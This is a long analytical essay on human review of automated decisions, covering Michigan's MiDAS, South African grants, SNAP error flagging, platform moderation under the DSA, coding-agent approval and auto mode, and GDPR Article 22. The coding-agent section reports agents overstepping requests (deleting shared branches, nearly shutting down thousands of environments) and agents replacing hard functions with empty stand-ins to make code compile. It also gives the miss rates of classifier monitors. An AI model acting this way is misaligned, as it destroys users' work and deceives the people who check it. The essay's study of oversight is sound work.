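The agency later re-examined its findings, starting with those that MiDAS had made without staff involvement. The number of automated findings in the table comes from Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, and the results for cases with staff involvement come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

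| | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings re-examined | about 22,000 | 14,454 |
| Overturned | about 93% | 47.5% |
| Upheld | about 7% | 52.5% |

The share of false accusations was half as high when staff were involved. Their involvement may not explain the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. The cases that reached staff may have had better evidence from the start, for example because the claimant had answered a letter or the employer had sent records.

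A rough calculation suggests that the groups did differ. Suppose that 93 of every 100 cases MiDAS flagged for staff were also false, and that staff upheld all seven true ones. To reach an error rate of 47.5%, they would have had to uphold only about six false ones and dismiss the other 87. At 13 findings per 100 flags, their 28,000 findings would have required about 210,000 flags, four times the number of fraud findings the agency issued in total. Staff may well have caught some errors, but they probably also received stronger cases.

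Wage averaging also complicates the comparison. It accounted for 72% of the reversals in the staff group, or about 4,950 cases. The agency overturned about 1,900 of the other 9,500 findings, or 20%. So most of the errors that got past staff came from the agency's own method, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A caseworker who follows that method makes the same mistake as the software. The agency did not publish the same breakdown for the fully automated findings, so the effect of averaging on the 93% is unknown.

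Overturning a finding also doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which employers often didn't readily do, so some of these claimants may have worked while receiving benefits. But the agency was checking its own decisions, and some of the people whose findings it upheld may have lacked the records to defend themselves.

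About 1,000 of the reversals came from ordinary casework, in which the agency reached the claimant and learned something it hadn't known. About 500 more were made because information had arrived after the decision and nobody had taken it into account. These cases are better evidence for human review than the gap between 93% and 47.5%, because they show what a caseworker could have found out before accusing anyone.

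Kohl applies the 93% figure to more than 60,000 findings, but the agency measured it only for those that MiDAS made alone. If the rest of the staff group were wrong as often as the first 14,454, the agency wrongly issued about 34,000 of the 50,000 findings, or two thirds. Many accounts also say that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people, but the agency gives that number as the total it accused, including people whose findings it upheld.

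### Refunds and new rules in Michigan

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have had to investigate each case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The legislature wrote these changes into law and later lowered the penalty from 400% to 100%, which is still among the highest in the country. In 2023 the US Department of Labor issued guidance that, according to Kohl, bars all states from letting software make fraud findings without human review. Michigan's rule is more demanding in one respect, because it specifies what staff have to do. A rule that requires only "human review" could still allow a caseworker to approve a finding based on averaged wages without investigating it.

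In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each. Some of them had lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt. As of 2024, the agency was still collecting from others who had missed the 30-day deadline, in some cases by taking part of their wages. Michigan had spent more than $45 million on MiDAS and expected its replacement to cost another $78 million.

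### Bank deposits and a South African grant

South Africa uses software to decide who gets a benefit in the first place. Its Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that rules from 2022 allow only online applications. Software checks each applicant's bank account and government databases, and in many cases its result is final under the rules.

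One test is whether the applicant has received a bank deposit, but the money could be a loan or belong to a relative who has no account. Like Robodebt, the software wrongly treats an easily obtained figure as proof of income. A caseworker could ask what the deposit was for. Without one, the applicant has to appeal to explain it, and the appeal is also online.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated that about 18.3 million people belonged to the target group. The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the software's error rate, because some people may never have applied for lack of internet access, and the 2022 rules changed more than the method of checking. To separate these causes, the government would have to let caseworkers decide a random sample of refused applications from scratch.

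In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. Two campaigning organisations had argued that the process unfairly denied help to millions of people legally entitled to it. The government appealed, and in late August 2026 the case was due before the Supreme Court of Appeal.

### Software that flags errors in American food aid

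Michigan now uses AI in another benefit programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The state's software, MiCARA, looks for errors and inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it, but this time a state employee, the eligibility specialist, makes the decision. Nevada uses a commercial system that gives possible errors a risk score so that staff can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia expects to have the same system fully running by early 2027.

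This arrangement avoids the worst features of MiDAS. It looks for mistakes rather than fraud, and nobody receives a demand because of a flag alone. Some of the mistakes may be underpayments, so correcting them can benefit the recipient.

The gains so far are modest. MiCARA checked 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in possible payment errors, less than $9 per case. Whether that covers the cost of staff time spent following up flags depends on how many flags there are and how many are wrong. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. Nevada's system cost about $1 million and helped staff find $130,000 in overpayments a month during its first two months. At that rate, it could pay for itself in about eight months. Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays.

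States have a much larger reason to buy such software. The federal government used to pay for all SNAP benefits, but under a new law most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost, depending on the rate. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, each step is worth $100 million. A million-dollar system that moves the state down one step saves far more than it costs, even if it finds very few overpayments.

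The finance writer Michael Ryan told Blake that the main error rate leaves out eligible people who are wrongly denied, because the government measures those mistakes separately. Suppose MiCARA flags a family because two payslips don't match, and the specialist can't resolve the discrepancy that day. Approving the claim for the wrong amount would raise the state's error rate, which may cost the state millions, while refusing an eligible family would leave the rate unchanged. The specialist makes the final decision, but her employer has a financial interest in denial. Michigan could check whether this affects her decisions by having a second specialist, unaware of the flags, decide some of the same cases.

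## Removing online posts at a scale no staff could review

TikTok, the short-video platform, removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). At that rate, it takes less than a day and a half to remove 783,000 uploads, the number of assessments Australia's Robodebt scheme planned to make in a year. Platforms of this size mostly have software remove content first and people review the removals that users contest.

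### A public record of removals

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes or restricts content to send the user a "statement of reasons", which must name the rule behind the decision and disclose any use of automation. Online platforms also send a copy without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023.

In 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. Much of this is unrelated to social media. A few marketplaces account for most of the total, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to Kieran Maynard's site of the same name, which regroups the data by platform.

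Platforms also fill in the fields differently. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The first two columns of figures in the table count actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, so the two should match. The last column covers all statements.

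| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report | Automation recorded in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | No decision fully automated |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 99% of decisions partly automated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated |
| X | none | 20.9 million | Practically none |

Facebook and Pinterest describe extensive automation in their reports, so the true share of automated decisions is probably higher than 43%. X sent only about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content. It reported making nearly all of these decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. TikTok sent no statements on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days.

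Standard templates for the reports, in force since July 2025, have not solved these problems. On 2 December, the Commission and the largest platforms were still discussing inconsistencies at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Even if the database were perfect, outsiders could only count removals, without checking whether any of them was right, because the statements don't include the posts themselves.

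### A video's path through TikTok

Platforms typically begin by comparing an upload with databases of known forbidden material and blocking any match, according to Ofcom, the British communications regulator. According to TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation*, software examines a new video's images, audio, title and keywords for signs that it breaks a rule. TikTok removes the video automatically if the software detects a violation with high confidence, and sends less certain cases to a moderator. If the software finds nothing, the video goes online.

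Suppose the software scores each video from 0 to 100% for how confident it is that the video breaks the rules, and the platform sets thresholds at 60% and 95%. The platform immediately removes a video that scores 98%, sends one that scores 75% to a moderator, and publishes one that scores 20%. Lowering the upper threshold to 85% would save moderators' time, but it would also automatically remove videos that score around 90%, and about one in ten of those is harmless if the scores are reliable. TikTok says it reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity.

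A moderator can still review a video that passes the automated check if a user reports it or it attracts many views. Checking popular videos again makes sense because a mistake about them affects more people.

When TikTok removes a video, it tells the creator why, and the creator can appeal to a moderator. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact appealed after TikTok removed its video with advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. Automated systems had flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour". TikTok rejected the appeal, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*.

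### What the reported error rates measure

Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025. This is the software's precision, the share of its removals that were correct. If precision was the same in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals in that period were wrong, or about 13,000 a day.

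Precision doesn't account for the harmful posts that software misses. Recall is meant to, by measuring the share of all violating posts that the software catches. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, the same as the share of violating content it said it had handled without human review. If that is not a coincidence, TikTok counted only the violations it eventually found, so posts that nobody found don't lower the figure.

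Accuracy, the share of all posts that software classifies correctly, can be the most misleading of the three measures. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. These figures are compatible because most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 posts out of 100,000 break the rules, and software removes 52 of those and two harmless ones. It would have classified 99.95% of the posts correctly but missed nearly half of the violations.

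### One minute for every decision

Having a person review each of the 3.8 billion decisions in the database for one minute would take 63 million hours. If a full-time reviewer works 850 hours in half a year, it would take about 75,000 reviewers to do this in that time.

Checking every TikTok video before publication would take far more safety staff than the company has. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 1.4 million people, while TikTok has just over 40,000 safety staff.

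Human review is more feasible if it covers only one platform's removals. Spending a minute on each of TikTok's 98 million automated removals in the EU would take about 1,900 people. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, so it has cut more jobs than this review would require. Checking all 259 million actions that TikTok reported for the second half of 2025, which include milder restrictions, would take about 5,100 people.

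Cost and delay are better objections to having people review these removals than the claim that it is impossible. While a video waited for a reviewer, it would either stay online, even if harmful, or stay hidden, even if harmless. A reviewer may also need more than a minute to understand a video that depends on context. And if only 2.4% of removals are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of those mistakes but wrongly restore more than 1.5% of the correctly removed posts make more mistakes than they fix.

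### Human review after the removal

The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to automate removals, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The article sets no minimum time per complaint, so a moderator could still approve the software's decision without reviewing the complaint.

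Appeals let users choose which decisions get reviewed. This has an advantage over selecting cases by confidence score, because the person who posted a video may know context that the software lacks. Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At the database's current pace, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, so users appeal roughly 1%. Spending ten minutes on every appeal would take about 8,000 full-time staff across all platforms, compared with 75,000 to spend one minute on every decision.

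Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms and is free for users. It made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, after an average of 65 days, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could review the content. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content and the user won by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right.

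Most of the defaults were about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but the centre received the content it needed to make a decision in fewer than 150 of these cases.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions are not binding. A Czech photographer got a picture back on Facebook about three months after submitting a dispute. But of more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society organisations had reported, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

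### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Platforms reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal, but the share of all their decisions that are wrong can differ from 30%. The table shows why, using hypothetical platforms that each remove a million posts. The example assumes that every appeal reaches the right answer.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
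| Wrong removals that users appeal | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong removals left standing | 14,000 | 194,000 |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but the two have identical appeal statistics. On platform A, 30% of the people with a wrongly removed post appeal, compared with 3% on platform B, where the button might be harder to find. If e is the error rate, and users appeal a share a of wrong removals and a share b of correct ones, the reversal rate is

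e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

The reversal rate equals the error rate e only if a and b are the same, that is, if people are equally likely to appeal whether or not they have a good case. As with insurance denials, people with a good case probably appeal more often, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But wrongly rejecting appeals lowers the reversal rate, so a platform could improve its figures this way while still removing just as many harmless posts.

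The dispute bodies' figures are even less representative of the error rate across all posts. Many of the cases at Appeals Centre Europe come from organisations that search for hate speech the platforms have left online. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of disputes over content left up and 52% of disputes over removed content.

If a platform restores only posts it wrongly removed, its reversals give a rough minimum for wrongful removals. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8% of those it removed. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by its European precision figure, and it could be missing errors among removals that nobody reconsidered. The European figure also covers comments, but the gap is still a reason for caution about the 2.4%.

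A random sample of all removals avoids the bias in appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses samples to estimate the share of its removals that were correct. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that this share was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. So up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram were wrong. Meta also states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both statements can be true because the second divides the mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which there was no reason to remove.

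Estimates based on samples still depend on how reviewers label them. In late 2025 the estimated share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected labelling.

### Speed, distress and missing context

The best argument for automatic removal is speed. An appeal can restore a harmless video that was removed by mistake, but removing a violent one late can't undo the harm to people who have already watched it. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) states that the company removed more than 90% of violating content before anyone had viewed it. The figure can include only violations that TikTok found, but people could hardly work as fast if they had to review every case.

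Automation also spares moderators some of the worst material. When TikTok (2021) expanded automatic removal, it hoped its staff would watch fewer distressing videos and have more time to review bullying, misinformation and hateful behaviour, where context matters more.

Software may also make fewer mistakes than people on some tasks. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result holds in ordinary use, requiring a person to make these decisions would leave more harmful posts online and remove more harmless ones.

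Automation is hardest to justify when a post's meaning depends on context. Full Fact's video resembled the material it warned about, and a news report or a joke can cause the same confusion. Software faults can also affect many posts at once. A bug at Meta in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

Smaller languages pose a further problem. The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that attacked Roma, Muslims, Jews and other groups, nearly all of them in Slovak. Automated filters had missed the posts, or the platforms had never assessed them. The centre found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platform's rules. Since digiQ chose the posts, that figure doesn't show how often filters fail in Slovak. The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates for each official EU language, which would help show this. But TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported the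 rates by country, and X covered only seven of the 24 languages.

### Fewer moderators

TikTok's moderation staff for the EU has fallen by 41% since its October 2024 report, although the company added 64 people in the first half of 2026. The earlier, larger workforce had no moderators dedicated to Maltese (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). The DSA doesn't prevent such cuts. It requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently but sets no staffing level, as the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025).

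OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) lists a June press report that Meta's AI plan could replace most human reviewers and save billions. Meta says it is phasing in the change and testing each step.

A platform can manage with fewer moderators if software takes over the clear cases, but moderators also hear appeals, and TikTok uses their decisions to correct its software. If a platform cuts too many moderators who speak Slovak or Maltese, it loses the people who could recognise mistakes in that language and the data that would help the software avoid future ones.

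## Coding agents and the approval of their actions

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to do software work. A developer types a request such as "fix the login page", and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result until it finishes or gets stuck. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A bad command can delete data or publish a password, so both programs can ask for a person's approval before acting.

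Unlike Cigna's doctors, who did not have to pay the bills they refused to cover, developers may lose a week of their own work if they approve a bad command. They still approve nearly everything, even though they have good reason to read commands first. In 2026, both companies began handing routine approvals to a second AI model.

### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

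With approval switched on, the agent shows such a command and waits for the developer's decision. In Codex, the developer can refuse the action, allow it once, or allow that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI. The developer can therefore stop a harmful command, but only by spotting the problem in a line of technical text, and may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

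Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the Spanish police officers who followed VioGén's advice 95% of the time, the high rate doesn't prove that people approve without checking, since most commands may be harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they object when they have something substantial to judge.

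To test developers' attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with the loss of vigilance in the laboratory experiments.

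The second model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through. Adding human review of every command would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so engineers handling their own company's database would probably catch more. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the test. But the gap is so large that developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the software.

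### Rules and a second model

Developers who tired of approval prompts first wrote rules to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python script, and a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

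A sandbox is a safer way to reduce prompts. It confines the agent to a limited area, such as the project's folder with no internet access, and lets it work freely there. This reduces L, the harm from an uncorrected error in the review inequality, so fewer actions are worth checking.

The second model handles actions that could do more damage. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action passes through up to three steps:

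1. The program allows actions that only read or search files, along with anything the user's narrower rules permit.
2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, checks everything else before it runs.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Codex works similarly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the second model only decides on actions that would otherwise need a person's approval.

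Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, show the effect of automated review on 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a developer, but a second model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At ten seconds per prompt, developers' review time fell from two hours to half a minute.

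In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. For most actions, this moved the developer from approving each one in advance (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

### Misses and false alarms

The second model's error rate depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the least favourable result, from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They ran 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

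| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, planted commands | 86.4% | not reported |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 11.0% | not reported |
| Auto mode, real incidents and traffic at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, the 128 scenarios | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Codex's second model, artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% | not reported |

The 17% comes from 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The 128 scenarios included many vague requests, which helps explain the much higher miss rate. The 81.0% also covers the whole system, so it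 may include harmful edits that never reached the classifier. Developers can prevent some of these misses by saying exactly what the agent may delete or change.

Anthropic chose to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The classifier's quick first check blocks 8.5% of safe actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. OpenAI made a similar choice for the AI model that reviews its developers' code, reasoning that people will bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. The number of developers who had already switched off Claude Code's checks supports this argument.

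Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

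### Longer runs with fewer interruptions

Developers were giving agents more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user stops it.

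Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that reading, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it.

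The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. An engineer who is asleep cannot interrupt the agent, so overseeing such a run consists of setting limits in the evening and checking the work in the morning. Nuro uses these runs for tasks with a measurable goal, such as reducing a program's memory use, which makes the results easier to check.

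### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days that May, with about 64 copies running at a time and one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that was not yet public.

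The agents translated nearly 49,000 lines a day. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, keeping up would have taken 15 people working eight-hour days. The Rust version was also longer than the original, and the final change added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,500 hours to read at that speed. That is nearly half of the three person-years that Sumner estimates the whole job would have taken by hand.

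Automatic checks replaced most of this reading. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One noticed that the program would free the same memory twice, although the code had compiled without errors.

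The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, with more than 60,000 tests on Linux alone. Bun's developers had written the tests in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Sumner merged the new code only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test had passed on all platforms.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read through them and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the run, he monitored the agents and read much of the new code alongside the original. When something went wrong, he usually corrected the process rather than the code. For example, when some agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

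By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed, while the new version had fixed 128 old ones. One new fault came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. In Rust, the released version of the program skips such checks, so it never added the file, although the development version worked normally. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too, so reading all the code would not have guaranteed a better result.

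The agents' work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Three engineers working for a year would cost $600,000, assuming $200,000 each, but Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand. Rewrites like this often take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives an example in which a nine-month estimate becomes 18 months or more because the original program keeps changing.

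### Tasks that agents don't finish

Few projects have a working original to copy and tens of thousands of tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well agents do tasks from OpenAI's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share of tasks agents finished without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

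An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work if its failures are easy to recognise. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes k minutes. If the person has to start from scratch after a failure, delegating saves time on average when

k < p·T

For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, the limit is 83 minutes. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, which would make the limits for a three-hour task 142 and 45 minutes. The formula assumes that the check catches every failure, and the harm from a missed failure can far outweigh the time saved.

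The agents succeed partly because people help them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who only supervised would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

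### The work left for people

Developers have so little time per hour of agent work that they have to choose what to check. Some set limits in advance. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier evaluates the action. Nuro's engineers use such rules to block the most dangerous delete commands. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

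Blocked actions also need attention. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one. In one incident at Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand machine environments and delete jobs that were training AI models. A person may need to find out why the agent tried this and decide whether to end the run.

Finished work adds to what people must review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. More active developers may be more likely to use it, but if auto mode does cause the increase, their colleagues have about a quarter more changes to review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who work less closely with the code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. But automation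 can improve oversight if developers spend the time they save on checking.

Some developers still approve each action when a mistake would be serious. Chad Kunsman of Gusto does so when an agent works on systems that customers rely on, and Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. The 13.6% catch rate casts doubt on whether manual approval offers much protection. It may work better when prompts are rare and clearly important, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. A company could test how well approval works by occasionally showing its own engineers a harmless fake command, as Anthropic did with the paid testers.

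## What European and British law counts as a human decision

European Union law limits which decisions about people a lender or employer may leave entirely to software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The restriction no longer applies once a person takes part in the decision, but Article 22 does not specify how much that person has to do.

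### Article 22 and the cheapest reviewer

Article 22 lets an organisation leave a significant decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

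An organisation escapes these duties by adding a human to the process, so it has an incentive to add someone who does as little as possible. Green (2022) warns in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such laws may encourage superficial oversight because, if they are read literally, any nominal human involvement satisfies them.

A hypothetical lender shows how strong the incentive is. Its software refuses 100,000 applicants a year, and 5% of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on a case catch 60% of the errors, as in the earlier example. If the software refuses applicants without human review, 5% of those wrongly refused and 1% of those rightly refused contest the decision, and each complaint takes twenty minutes to handle.

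| Arrangement | Staff time | Wrong refusals corrected (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each refusal for ten minutes | about 16,700 hours | 3,000 |
| A person clicks "confirm" after five seconds | about 140 hours | practically none |
| Software refuses alone and applicants can contest | 400 hours | up to 250 |

A reviewer who spends five seconds on each case costs the least and helps applicants the least. If the law counted that reviewer's click as a human decision, applicants would be worse off than with no reviewer, because they would lose their right to contest the decision.

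European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap. Their joint guidance, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender that relies on the five-second click therefore needs one of the three exceptions, just as if it had no reviewer. But to enforce this, a regulator has to find out what the reviewer did.

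### SCHUFA and the score behind the refusal

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

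That argument has some force, because SCHUFA does not grant or refuse loans, and a bank can lend to someone with a poor score. On this view, the score is a preparatory step, like a reference from a former landlord, and only the bank's refusal is a decision.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22. The answer came in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The judges went through three conditions:

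1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes any "measure" that significantly affects someone. The judges considered this broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring met this condition.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

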